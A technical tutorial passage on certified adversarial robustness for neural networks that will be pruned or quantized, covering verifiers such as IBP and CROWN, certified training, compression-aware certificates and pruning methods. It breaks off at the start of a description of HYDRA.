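# Certified training for neural networks that will be pruned or quantized

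## Robustness certificates, certified training and compression

Compression-aware certified training produces neural networks that stay provably robust after compression. It combines two fields that developed separately. Neural network verification proves that a network's answer does not change when its input changes slightly. Model compression reduces the memory, energy and time a network needs, so that it can run on a phone or a car's computer. Combining the two fields takes some care because a proof holds only for one particular set of weights (the numbers a network learns in training), and compression changes those weights.

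Interest in such proofs comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies them. The usual way to look for them is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly shifts the input in the direction that raises the network's error and pulls it back whenever it leaves the permitted range. If PGD finds no adversarial example, that is only weak evidence that none exists. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which 200 PGD steps, with ten random restarts, found no change to a handwritten eight that fooled a small network. An exhaustive search then found a permitted change that made the network classify the image as a two.

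### Regions, accuracies and radii

For an input x₀ and a radius ε, the permitted changes usually form an ℓ∞ ball:

B(x₀, ε) = { x : |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i }

In an image, this lets each pixel value change by up to ε, independently of the others. Results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, mostly use ε = 2/255 or ε = 8/255, which is two or eight brightness steps in an 8-bit image. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, the usual radii are 0.1 and 0.3, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

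A classifier gives each class j a score, or logit, f_j(x) and picks the class with the highest score. If y is the correct class, its margin over another class j is f_y(x) − f_j(x). A verifier computes guaranteed bounds on these margins. If it finds a lower bound above zero for every j ≠ y that holds throughout the ball, the result is a robustness certificate, which guarantees that no permitted change alters the prediction for this network, at this input and this ε.

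Standard accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy at ε is the share that it classifies correctly and for which the verifier also finds a certificate, so it depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as on the network. Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver ten minutes per image, tried a less compute-intensive method on the images it had not decided, and counted any still undecided as vulnerable. Treating timeouts as failures in this way can make certified accuracy too low but not too high.

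The certified radius is the largest ε at which a given verifier still succeeds on a given input. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, find it by binary search, raising ε when the verifier succeeds, lowering it when it fails, and stopping at a chosen tolerance. The result is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The exact distance is far harder to compute. For networks built from ReLUs, units that compute max(0, z), the problem is NP-complete, and Zhang and colleagues note that Reluplex, an early exact solver, could take several hours on one input to a network of 300 neurons.

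### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) requires the least computation of any useful verifier. It treats the ball as a box with centre x₀ and half-width ε in each coordinate, and passes that box through the network one layer at a time.

Suppose the box entering an affine layer z = Wx + b has centre μ and half-widths r. The box leaving it has

centre Wμ + b and half-width |W| r,

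where |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The absolute values are there because the worst case for an output raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one, so all the contributions add up whatever their sign. A ReLU is simpler. Since max(0, z) never decreases as z grows, applying it to the two ends of each interval gives the two ends of the new one. After the last layer, the lower bound on the correct score minus the upper bound on a rival score is a valid lower bound on the margin. Gowal and colleagues tighten this last step a little by merging the subtraction into the final affine layer, which lets some weights cancel before the absolute values go on. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

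IBP's bounds are loose because a box records the range of each neuron but not how neurons vary together. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a small network in which the wrong class's score always stays at least 0.3 below the right one's. IBP can only establish that the wrong score exceeds the right one by at most 0.6, so it fails to certify the network even though it is robust. The errors compound in larger networks. Müller and colleagues found that most typical linear and convolutional layers widen the box by a factor of 10 to 100, so without special training its width grows exponentially with depth.

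ReLUs also add error when they are unstable, meaning that their input interval has a negative lower bound and a positive upper bound. The neuron is then off in one part of the region and on in the other, and IBP covers both cases with one box. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) contrasts that box with the considerably tighter convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains every possible pair of input and output for the neuron.

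### Linear bounds and branch and bound

CROWN, the verifier that Zhang and colleagues introduced, keeps track of some of what the box throws away. Take an unstable ReLU whose input z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. CROWN encloses it between two straight lines:

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α anywhere from 0 to 1.

With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line caps the output at 0.5 when z = 0, where the IBP box would allow 1. A stable ReLU needs no such enclosure because it is already a straight line over the whole interval. CROWN then works backwards from the margin, replacing each layer by its linear bounds, until it has a lower bound aᵀx + c in terms of the input alone. The minimum of this bound over the ball is aᵀx₀ + c − ε‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of a. Most of the gain over IBP comes from taking the absolute value only once, at the end.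 If one input pixel raises both the correct score and a rival score, CROWN subtracts the two effects before taking the absolute value.

Any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so α can be chosen to tighten it. Zhang and colleagues set α to 0 or 1 for each neuron, whichever left the smaller gap. The later variant α-CROWN adjusts the values by gradient ascent until the bound stops improving much.

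Verifiers of this kind are sound but incomplete, so a positive bound proves robustness but a negative one is inconclusive. Complete verifiers always reach an answer given enough time, and most of them use branch and bound. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe the procedure in *Beta-CROWN*. The verifier picks an unstable ReLU, divides the problem into the case where its input is non-negative and the case where it is negative, and bounds each case separately. The neuron is linear in each case, so the bounds tighten. Cases with a positive bound are finished, and the verifier splits the others on another neuron. Once it has split every unstable neuron, nothing is left to approximate, but the number of cases can double with every split, so running time depends heavily on the number of unstable neurons.

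Fast methods such as CROWN originally had no way to use the information that a split provides, and verifiers fell back on slow linear programming instead. Wang and colleagues brought the splits into the bound through additional multipliers, written β, and cut verification time by up to a factor of a thousand on standard tests. The resulting tool, α,β-CROWN, is the one most papers on compressed networks would now reach for. It took first place again in this year's international competition, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report. They also point out a gap that competitions have to manage: many verification algorithms reason about real numbers, while the network runs in finite-precision floating point, and inputs very close to a decision boundary can come out differently. (A network that computes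 in integers departs further from real arithmetic and needs a verifier that models its rounding.)

### Training a network so that proofs succeed

None of this helps much on a network that wasn't trained for it. Müller and colleagues used IBP's intervals to count unstable ReLUs on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. They found that 65.5% were unstable in a network trained against PGD attacks, compared with 1.18% in one trained with IBP. Certified training makes fewer neurons unstable by including the verifier's bounds in the loss.

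For IBP, the recipe of Gowal and colleagues goes as follows. Propagate the box and build a vector of worst-case scores ẑ(ε), in which the correct class takes its lower bound and every other class its upper bound. Then minimise

L = κ · ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(ẑ(ε), y),

where z holds the ordinary scores at x₀ and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, ln(1 + Σ exp(z_j − z_y)) with the sum over the wrong classes j. Cross-entropy rises when a wrong score rises or the correct score falls, so ℓ(ẑ(ε), y) is at least as large as the loss at any point in the ball. It is a true upper bound on the worst case. Training on it from the first step is unstable, and so Gowal and colleagues begin with ε = 0 and κ = 1, which is ordinary training, and slowly raise ε to its target while lowering κ, in practice to ½.

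Tighter bounds usually do not make better training losses. Gowal and colleagues found that a network trained with IBP adapts until IBP's crude bound becomes tight on it. Müller and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, attribute the poorer results of tighter relaxations to the harder optimisation problems they create. However, keeping the boxes small considerably reduces the network's ability to fit the data. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, an IBP network in Müller and colleagues' comparison reached 66.84% standard accuracy and 52.85% certified accuracy.

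SABR, their own method, relaxes the pressure by propagating a smaller box. For each training input:

1. Choose a ratio λ between 0 and 1 and set τ = λε.
2. Run PGD over the whole ball B(x₀, ε) to find a point x* with high loss.
3. Move x* just far enough inwards, to a point x′, that a box of half-width τ around x′ fits inside the ball.
4. Push B(x′, τ) through the network with IBP and use the worst-case loss from that small box.

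At λ = 1 this is IBP training, and as λ approaches zero it becomes adversarial training on single points. Müller and colleagues report 79.24% standard and 62.84% certified accuracy in the same setting, about 12 and 10 percentage points higher than IBP.

A low SABR loss does not certify robustness over the full ball, because the loss is not an upper bound on the worst case there. IBP correctly bounds the loss inside the small box but not in the rest of the ball, and PGD may have put the box in the wrong place. With λ = 0.05, a value Müller and colleagues use in several experiments, the box is a twentieth as wide as the ball along each of an image's 3,072 coordinates, so it covers almost none of the ball's volume.

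Training on small boxes does not make the later certificates unsound. The loss only steers the weights during training. The weights are then fixed, and a sound verifier, in Müller and colleagues' case the branch-and-bound tool MN-BaB, examines the entire ball around each test input. If the small boxes missed a weakness, the verifier fails on the affected inputs and certified accuracy drops. The choice of verifier matters more than it did with IBP training, because IBP alone underestimates the robustness of a SABR network. When Müller and colleagues reduced λ, the certified accuracy that IBP could establish fell quickly, while the figure from MN-BaB at first rose, because the less constrained networks were more accurate and still provably robust under a more precise analysis.

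The size of SABR's lead is less clear than those first comparisons suggested. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retuned the main methods with equal search budgets and compared them across the whole range of trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy. At ε = 2/255, SABR led on standard accuracy, and MTL-IBP, which trains on a weighted sum of the IBP loss and an adversarial loss, was slightly ahead on certified accuracy. At 8/255, all the methods, including the original IBP, performed about equally. Part of the older gap was due to poor tuning. Later authors had dropped the gradual shift from ordinary to certified loss as unnecessary, but it turned out to help IBP considerably. Kaulen and colleagues also confirmed that tuning on the test set, a common practice, inflates results, so a published certified accuracy is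 probably somewhat optimistic even where every individual proof is correct.

### Pruning and quantization

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero. The most common rule removes the weights with the smallest magnitude, on the assumption that they contribute least. It keeps a weight w if |w| > t, where t is a chosen threshold, and sets it to zero otherwise. Sparsity is the share of weights removed.

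Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, while structured pruning removes whole neurons or channels, along with all the weights leading into and out of them. *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the practical trade-off. Unstructured pruning usually preserves accuracy better because it can select weights one by one, but the layers keep their shape with zeros scattered through them, so ordinary hardware gains little speed. Structured pruning produces a narrower network that runs faster but usually loses some accuracy.

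Pruning methods also differ in whether they rank weights across the whole network or within each layer. Global pruning ranks all the weights together, so at 50% sparsity one layer may lose most of its weights and another hardly any. Local pruning ranks within each layer and removes the same share from each. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (Xu and Singh, 2025) tests various combinations, such as local unstructured pruning by absolute value and global structured pruning by the ℓ2 norm of each channel. For a target sparsity s, the threshold should be the s-th quantile of the magnitudes, but the paper's appendix prints 1 − s, which at 70% sparsity would remove only 30% of the weights.

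Quantization keeps every weight but stores it in fewer bits. In uniform quantization the permitted values are evenly spaced. With step size q, rounding to the nearest permitted value gives

Q(w) = q · ⌊w/q + ½⌋,

and the error is at most q/2. The step usually follows from the range of the weights. If they run from −1 to 1 and 8 bits offer 256 levels, then q = 2/255, or about 0.0078, and no weight moves by more than 0.004. That looks negligible for a single weight. But a neuron adds up many of them, and with 512 inputs of size 1 the errors could in the worst case shift its value by about 2. Weights outside the chosen range get clipped to its nearest end, and for them the q/2 limit no longer holds.

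Many quantized networks both store and compute with low-bit integers. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) describes a layer of such a network, which sums integer products, multiplies the result by a scale factor, rounds down, and clips values too large for the available bits. Post-training quantization converts a finished floating-point network into this form, while quantization-aware training imitates the rounding during training so that the weights adjust to it. Lechner and colleagues were motivated by an earlier finding by Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner that a network verified as robust in floating point can become vulnerable once quantized.

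### Four versions of a two-neuron network

A network small enough to check by hand shows what compression does to a certificate. It has two inputs and two output scores:

y1 = ReLU(1.0·x1 + 0.3·x2)
y2 = ReLU(0.6·x1 − 0.2·x2)

The input is x = (1, 1), the correct class is the first, and ε = 0.3, so each input ranges from 0.7 to 1.3. IBP gives y1 a centre of 1.3 and a half-width of (1.0 + 0.3) × 0.3 = 0.39, so its lower bound is 0.91. For y2, the centre is 0.4 and the half-width is (0.6 + 0.2) × 0.3 = 0.24, so its upper bound is 0.64. The margin y1 − y2 is at least 0.91 − 0.64 = 0.27, which is positive, so the input is certified.

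Magnitude pruning of the weights 1.0, 0.3, 0.6 and −0.2 removes −0.2 at 25% sparsity, and also 0.3 at 50%. Quantizing the original weights with a very coarse step of 0.5 turns them into 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

| Version | Range of y1 | Range of y2 | IBP bound on y1 − y2 | Exact minimum of y1 − y2 | Certified radius by IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.91 to 1.69 | 0.16 to 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
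| −0.2 removed | 0.91 to 1.69 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| −0.2 and 0.3 removed | 0.70 to 1.30 | 0.42 to 0.78 | −0.08 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Original rounded to multiples of 0.5 | 1.05 to 1.95 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The first pruning step halves the bound, the second loses the certificate, and rounding makes the certificate stronger than the original. These outcomes could not have been predicted from the original figure of 0.27. A certificate applies to one set of weights, so every change of weights needs a new one unless a separate argument shows that the outputs can change only by a limited amount.

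The pruned rows also show that sparsity can make verification harder even when it narrows the intervals. Li and colleagues observe that the interval leaving a linear layer has width 2|W|r, so zeroing weights should narrow it and make verification easier. Here, removing both weights reduces the sum of the two half-widths from 0.63 to 0.48, but it also moves the centres. The weight −0.2 had lowered the wrong class's score and 0.3 had raised the right one's. Without them the distance between the centres shrinks from 0.9 to 0.4, which outweighs the gain from narrower intervals. In a deep network, where interval widths multiply from layer to layer and unstable neurons add to the error, the gain from narrowing may well be larger than the loss from moving the centres, but only measuring the pruned network can show whether it is.

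The negative bound in the third row comes from the looseness of IBP, not from an adversarial example. With both weights removed, y1 equals x1 and y2 equals 0.6·x1 throughout the region, so the true margin is 0.4·x1, which is at least 0.28. IBP gives a negative bound because it uses x1 = 0.7 to bound y1 and x1 = 1.3 to bound y2, although no single input has both values. CROWN subtracts the coefficients first and gets exactly 0.28, so a slightly better verifier certifies the same pruned weights that fail under IBP. All four versions classify the input correctly for every ε below 1, but the radius that IBP can certify ranges from 0.25 to 0.50.

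## Deciding what must survive compression

The claim that a network "stays certifiable after compression" can mean several things, some much harder to achieve than others. Before training, a developer has to decide which compressed networks the claim covers, whether all of them or only one must pass, and what counts as keeping a certificate.

### Which networks the claim covers

The narrowest claim covers one known version of the network, such as the 8-bit integer version that will run on a particular chip. Lechner and colleagues take this approach, training and certifying the quantized network itself. A certificate for the 8-bit version guarantees nothing about a 4-bit version of the same weights.

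A wider claim covers a range of levels under a known procedure, for example every sparsity up to 70% under global magnitude pruning. Without retraining, this procedure produces a fixed sequence of networks, each with one weight fewer than the last. The two-neuron network has five such versions, from 0% to 100% sparsity, and IBP's lower bounds on their margins at the input (1, 1) are 0.27, 0.13, −0.08, 0.70 and 0. Certificates at 25% and 75% therefore don't imply one at 50%. The margin at 75% is large only because the second score is always zero, so the network can never predict the second class. A real network has too many levels to test them all, so the claim should list the ones the developer checked.

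The widest claim covers every network within a given distance in weight space, meaning that no weight has moved by more than some r. It suits quantization to the nearest permitted value, where r = q/2 covers every weight that is not clipped. (Rules that always round down, or round at random, can move a weight by almost q.) Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, derive bounds of this kind. If each weight in one hidden layer may move by r, each neuron there moves by at most r‖z‖₁, where z holds the activations entering the layer. Each later layer can multiply the error by up to ‖W‖∞, the largest sum of absolute weights into any of its neurons. For a fixed input, the margin between classes i and j then changes by at most

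r · ‖z‖₁ · (product of ‖W‖∞ over the later hidden layers) · ‖W_i − W_j‖₁,

where W_i and W_j are the last layer's weights for the two classes. Their full theorem lets every layer and the input move at once. Robustness to input changes is no substitute for such a bound: on a small MNIST network, Tsai and colleagues found that adversarial training on inputs left the network as vulnerable to weight changes as ordinary training did, or more so.

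The product of norms makes these bounds loose in deep networks. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) criticizes similar bounds in *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) for the same reason, and instead derives a formula for the smallest weight change that breaks a network's robustness.

Even a perfect bound would not make this claim suitable for pruning. In the two-neuron example, every network within 0.2 of the original is robust at (1, 1), with a margin of at least 0.07 over the region. That covers removing the weight −0.2. Removing the weight 0.3 as well requires r = 0.3, but that distance also includes the network with y1 = ReLU(0.7·x1) and y2 = ReLU(0.9·x1 + 0.1·x2), which misclassifies (1, 1) because its outputs there are 0.7 and 1.0. So it is impossible to prove that every network within 0.3 is robust,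 even though the pruned network is.

A bound on weight changes also leaves out the rounding of activations. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) gives a small example in which quantizing the weights alone shifts the output by up to 0.044, and quantizing the activations too raises this to 0.067.

### One good network or every network

Let C be the set of compressed networks that the claim covers. For one input x, an existential claim and a universal claim read:

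there exists c in C such that, for all x′ in B(x, ε), c classifies x′ correctly;

for all c in C and all x′ in B(x, ε), c classifies x′ correctly.

The two-neuron network shows how much they differ. Pruning to 25% sparsity removes one of its four weights, so there are four possible masks. The table gives the exact minimum margin of the correct class at ε = 0.3 for the inputs (1, 1), which belongs to the first class, and (1, −1.5), which belongs to the second.

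| Weight removed | Margin at (1, 1) | Margin at (1, −1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| 1.0 | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 | −0.28 |
| 0.6 | 0.91 | −0.70 |
| −0.2 (magnitude pruning) | 0.49 | −0.16 |

At (1, 1) the existential claim is true, since three masks work, and the universal claim is false because removing 1.0 breaks the network.

The order of the quantifiers matters when there is more than one input. Every input in the table has a mask that keeps the network robust. Removing 0.6 works for (1, 1), and removing 1.0 works for (1, −1.5), but no single mask works for both. A device runs one network on all its inputs, so the useful claim is that there is one mask that keeps the network robust on every input.

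Whether a developer needs one compressed network to pass or all of them depends mostly on who does the compressing. A developer who prunes the network and ships the result needs one good version, and must be able to find it. If a customer, compiler or device picks the compression level later, every version they might pick has to pass. Training objectives don't always match these needs. The ideal objective behind Xu and Singh's training method, CACTUS, scores each sparsity level by its best possible pruning mask. The practical objective averages the loss over a small set of compressed networks, so one network can do badly even when the average loss is low.

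The guarantee can also be weakened to cover only a share of the inputs. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) certifies that the original and compressed outputs stay within a tolerance on at least a share γ of the inputs. Li, Song and Li consider it too strict to require this on every input, because a pass-or-fail check cannot distinguish a compressed network that fails on 0.5% of inputs from one that fails on 10%. The weaker guarantee is reasonable when errors arise by chance. It is a poor replacement for a robustness certificate, because an attacker can search for the remaining inputs, and a ball that is 99.9% safe by volume may still contain an adversarial example.

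### Inherited and fresh certificates

A compressed network can be certified either by running a verifier on it without using the original network's proof (fresh certification), or by combining that proof with a bound on how much compression changed the outputs (an inherited certificate).

The simplest inheritance argument is a margin test. Suppose that the original network f has a margin of at least m throughout the region, and that no output of the compressed network g differs from f's by more than d there. The correct score can fall by at most d and a rival score can rise by at most d, so

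g_y(x) − g_j(x) ≥ (f_y(x) − d) − (f_j(x) + d) ≥ m − 2d.

The certificate carries over whenever m > 2d.

Removing the weight −0.2 from the two-neuron network leaves y1 unchanged and raises y2 by 0.2·x2, which is at most 0.26 in the region around (1, 1). So d = 0.26, and IBP's margin of 0.27 is below the required 2d = 0.52. The test fails because it allows for a fall in y1 that cannot happen. Bounding the change in the margin directly shows that it falls by at most 0.26, which leaves 0.27 − 0.26 = 0.01, so the certificate still holds. A tighter bound on the original network's margin would also have helped, since the exact minimum of 0.63 exceeds 0.52.

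Fresh certification with IBP gives a larger margin of 0.13. The inherited bound is worse because it adds two worst cases that can't occur at the same input. IBP sets x2 to 0.7 when it bounds the original y2 from above, but the change in y2 is largest at x2 = 1.3. With 0.3 removed as well, the margin could fall by up to 0.65, so inheritance fails even from the exact margin of 0.63. Yet the pruned network's true margin never drops below 0.28, so a failed margin test doesn't show that the network has lost its robustness.

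Several tools can bound the difference between two networks, but they must bound the right quantity. In *QEBVerif*, Zhang and colleagues define a classifier's quantization error by the score of the predicted class alone. Removing −0.2 would meet an analogous definition at any tolerance because y1 does not change, even though the rival score rises by up to 0.26. The bound must also be small enough to be useful. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022) calls a smaller network an "assured" compression if its output provably stays within a stated distance of the original's. In its numerical example, that distance is about 26, so under the crude test a classifier would need a margin above 52 for the smaller network to inherit any guarantee.

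Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, distinguish closeness of outputs from Top-1 equivalence, which means that both networks choose the same class on every input in the region. If the original network is certified on that region, the compressed network inherits the certificate exactly when the two are Top-1 equivalent there. The paper proves that deciding Top-1 equivalence is coNP-complete, so in the worst case it is as hard as verifying a single network. It also proves that a bound on the difference between outputs generally does not help unless the original's top score leads the others by a sufficient margin. This margin can be derived from the network's confidence. If the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, gives a class at least δ, then that class's score leads every other by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)). At 90% confidence the margin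 is about 2.2, so each score could move by almost 1.1 without changing the chosen class.

A similar test works for randomized smoothing, a statistical method that adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the class that the network chooses most often. Let p be a lower bound on that class's probability, σ the size of the noise, and ζ an upper bound on how often the original and compressed networks disagree under that noise. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, prove that the compressed network's smoothed prediction stays the same within an ℓ2 radius of σΦ⁻¹(p − ζ) if p − ζ is above one half, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For 8-bit quantization they measured an average ζ of 0.009 on a CIFAR-10 network. With σ = 1, a ζ of that size shrinks the radius from 0.84 to 0.81 when p = 0.8, but from 3.09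 to 2.33 when p = 0.999, so their algorithm samples the compressed network afresh when p is close to 1. Reusing the original network's results also saves less time when compression is heavier. On ImageNet, after pruning 20% of the weights, it was slower than starting again at two of the three noise levels.

Verifiers can also reuse intermediate results. If compression changes only the early layers, and their output box fits inside a box the verifier has already certified, the rest of the old proof still applies. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of reuse across many queries on the same network in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, and found that the share of queries whose boxes fit varied widely. A box that covers many queries must include all their unstable neurons, and may then be too loose to certify.

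For one target or a short list of compression levels, fresh certification is usually the better standard, since it verifies the network that will run. A guarantee for every network within a distance r needs an inherited certificate or a single proof over inputs and weights together, because there are far too many such networks to verify one at a time.

### Average accuracy and individual certificates

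When the verifier is rerun on a compressed network, it can succeed about as often as before but on different inputs. Suppose it certifies the original network on inputs 1 to 60 out of 100, and the compressed network on inputs 1 to 45 and 61 to 75. Certified accuracy is 60% both times, but 15 inputs have lost their certificate and 15 others have gained one.

The certificate retention rate measures this directly:

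retention = (inputs certified both before and after compression) / (inputs certified before).

The retention rate here is 45/60, or 75%. Both verification runs should use the same ε, verifier and time limit. The average certified accuracies before and after compression give only a range for retention. If they are a and b, as fractions of the test set, at least a + b − 1 of the inputs are certified both times, so with a = b = 0.6 retention could be anything from 33% to 100%. Xu and Singh publish only averages. In one of their CIFAR-10 results, certified accuracy rises from 61.90% to 64.74% after pruning 70% of the weights, which is compatible with any retention rate from 43% to 100%.

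This kind of turnover is common in compressed language models, at least for ordinary answers. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that quantization usually changed accuracy by less than 1%, even though many individual answers flipped between right and wrong. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, examined 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. A decision flips when its margin falls by more than its original size, so the number of flips depends on how many decisions were already close to the boundary. Among close decisions, compression lowered the margin about as often as it raised it. If certificates behave similarly, gains and losses could roughly cancel in the average, though neither study tested certificates.

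*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) provides the nearest published measure for robustness. It counts "robustness negative flips", inputs on which an attack fails against the old model but succeeds against the new one, as a share of all test inputs. Such flips occurred even when the new model was more robust on average. The updates studied replace one model with another and the evidence comes from attacks, whereas a certificate can also disappear because the verifier produced looser bounds or ran out of time. Inputs that lost their certificates are therefore worth attacking, to separate those with a known adversarial example from those that are undecided.

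Retention matters when someone has relied on particular certificates, for instance by approving a system on a fixed list of safety scenarios. If the test set only serves to estimate performance on future inputs, a gained certificate offsets a lost one, and average certified accuracy is enough.

### A specification to fill in

The entries on the right are examples for a pruned image classifier, and the numbers are placeholders.

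| To state before training | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Input region | ℓ∞ ball, ε = 2/255 |
| Compression procedure | Global magnitude pruning, no retraining, 32-bit weights |
| Networks covered | Sparsities of 25%, 50% and 70% |
| Which of them must pass | Every one |
| Type of certificate | Fresh, from α,β-CROWN with five minutes per input; timeouts count as failures |
| Test inputs | 1,000 images kept out of training and tuning |
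| Minimum standard accuracy | 75% at each sparsity |
| Minimum certified accuracy | 60% at each sparsity |
| Minimum retention rate | 90% of the unpruned network's certificates |
| Inputs that may not lose their certificate | A named list, or none |
| Treatment of lost certificates | Attack each with PGD; report broken and undecided inputs separately |

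## Pruning to one chosen size under a certified objective

A specification is easiest to meet when it sets a single sparsity and the developer does the pruning. Only one compressed network then has to pass the verifier, and the developer can retrain its remaining weights. HYDRA, NRSLoss, FaShapley and VeriCompress, which date from 2020 to 2023, all work this way. All four can train on a certified loss, and they differ mainly in how they choose the weights to remove. The NRSLoss study also claims that pruning generally raises certified accuracy above that of the full network, which would make pruning worthwhile even when there is no need to save memory.

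### Why pruning can help a verifier

Pruning shrinks |W|r, which narrows the intervals that pass between layers. In a deep network, this can also make unstable neurons stable. Suppose a ReLU's input ranges from −0.1 to 0.9. If pruning an earlier layer narrows that range by a quarter without moving its centre, the range becomes 0.025 to 0.775, and the ReLU is linear over the whole range. The verifier then makes one fewer approximation, and the maximum number of cases that branch and bound might have to examine halves.

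Li and colleagues measured the effect on networks trained against attacks, without a certified loss. They tested a seven-layer convolutional network with 6.7 million weights on CIFAR-10 images at ε = 2/255, using β-CROWN as the verifier with a limit of 300 seconds per image. The dense network withstood an attack on 68.6% of the images, but β-CROWN could certify only 1.5%. After magnitude pruning removed 97% of the convolutional weights, the network withstood an attack on 55.4% of the images, and β-CROWN could certify 23.5%.

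True robust accuracy lies between the two figures for each network. Pruning therefore narrowed the range from 67 points to 32, but the 22-point gain in certified accuracy doesn't show that the network became more robust. It may well have become less robust, given the drop in accuracy under attack. Standard accuracy also fell, from 82.4% to 62.2%. Li and colleagues found that the share of unstable neurons generally fell as sparsity rose. They note that this benefit has a limit, because a network whose neurons are all stable is a linear function, which is too simple to classify photographs well.

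### A sensitivity bound that pruning cannot raise

Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, make a much stronger claim, that pruning never makes a network less robust. Their setting is reinforcement learning, in which a network called a policy picks actions from observations and collects rewards. An adversary may shift every observation by up to ε. Let V(s) be the total discounted reward that the policy can expect from state s without an adversary, and Ṽ(s) the same total under the most damaging adversary. For activations such as ReLU, whose slope never exceeds 1, the theorem states that

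max over s of [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α · c · L̃ · ε,

where L̃ is the product over all layers of min{‖W‖_F, √(‖W‖₁ · ‖W‖∞)}.

Here ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and ‖W‖₁ and ‖W‖∞ are the largest column sum and the largest row sum of absolute weights. The constant α depends on the rewards and the discount factor, and c depends on the type of policy. Setting a weight to zero cannot increase any of these norms, so it cannot increase the right-hand side.

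The theorem concerns an upper bound on the gap between clean and attacked reward. The gap can grow after pruning as long as it stays below the bound, and the bound is loose. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a largest reward per step of R, α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²]R is about 19,800R. For a policy that chooses among discrete actions, c is ¼, so the bound is about 4,950 · L̃ · ε · R. Total discounted reward always lies between −100R and 100R, so the gap can never exceed 200R. At ε = 0.05, the theorem therefore adds information only if L̃ is below about 0.8. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose and derive a tighter one, but they have no proof that pruning always lowers the tighter bound.

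A policy can also have a small gap and still perform poorly. A policy with every weight removed ignores its observations, so its reward is very low whether or not they are attacked. Pedley and colleagues account for this in a later theorem, which adds a separate term for the reward lost to pruning. Their experiments show the same trade-off, and pruning could hurt robustness in the everyday sense of still working under attack. On a simulated two-legged walker, reward under attack rose at first and then collapsed beyond 50% sparsity, while a simulated cheetah kept its normal performance up to about 70%.

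For a classifier, the missing quantity is the margin. If the margin at the unperturbed input is m(x₀) and no permitted change is longer than R in ordinary Euclidean distance, then the worst margin in the region is at least

m(x₀) − √2 · L̃ · R.

Pruning cannot increase L̃, but it can shrink m(x₀) faster than L̃. In the two-neuron network at (1, 1) with ε = 0.3, R is 0.3√2, and the amount to subtract is 0.6 · L̃.

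| Weights removed | Sensitivity bound L̃ | Margin at (1, 1) | Guaranteed margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.22 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| −0.2 | 1.20 | 0.70 | −0.02 |
| −0.2 and 0.3 | 1.17 | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| 1.0 | 0.69 | −0.10 | −0.52 |
| All four | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every removal lowers the sensitivity bound, as the theorem implies. But removing the weight −0.2 lowers the bound by only about 1% and the margin by 22%, so the guarantee is lost. Removing the largest weight nearly halves the bound, but the network then misclassifies the input even without an attack.

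*Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (Han and Kim, 2025) correctly states that low sensitivity implies robustness when the model is confident in its prediction. The margin plays the same role in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026), which uses the margin test m > 2d in the opposite direction. It verifies a pruned network, which takes less computation, and then transfers the proof to the original network.

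### HYDRA

Since pruning can damage the margin, it makes sense to choose the weights by their effect on the certified loss. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, treat the choice as an optimisation problem. Let θ be the trained weights and m a mask of zeros and ones. The aim is to find the mask that minimises the average robust loss of the network θ ⊙ m, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, with at most k ones in the mask. Gradient descent cannot work on zeros and ones directly, so HYDRA gives each weight a continuous score:

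1. Pre-train the dense network with a robust loss, which can be certified or adversarial.
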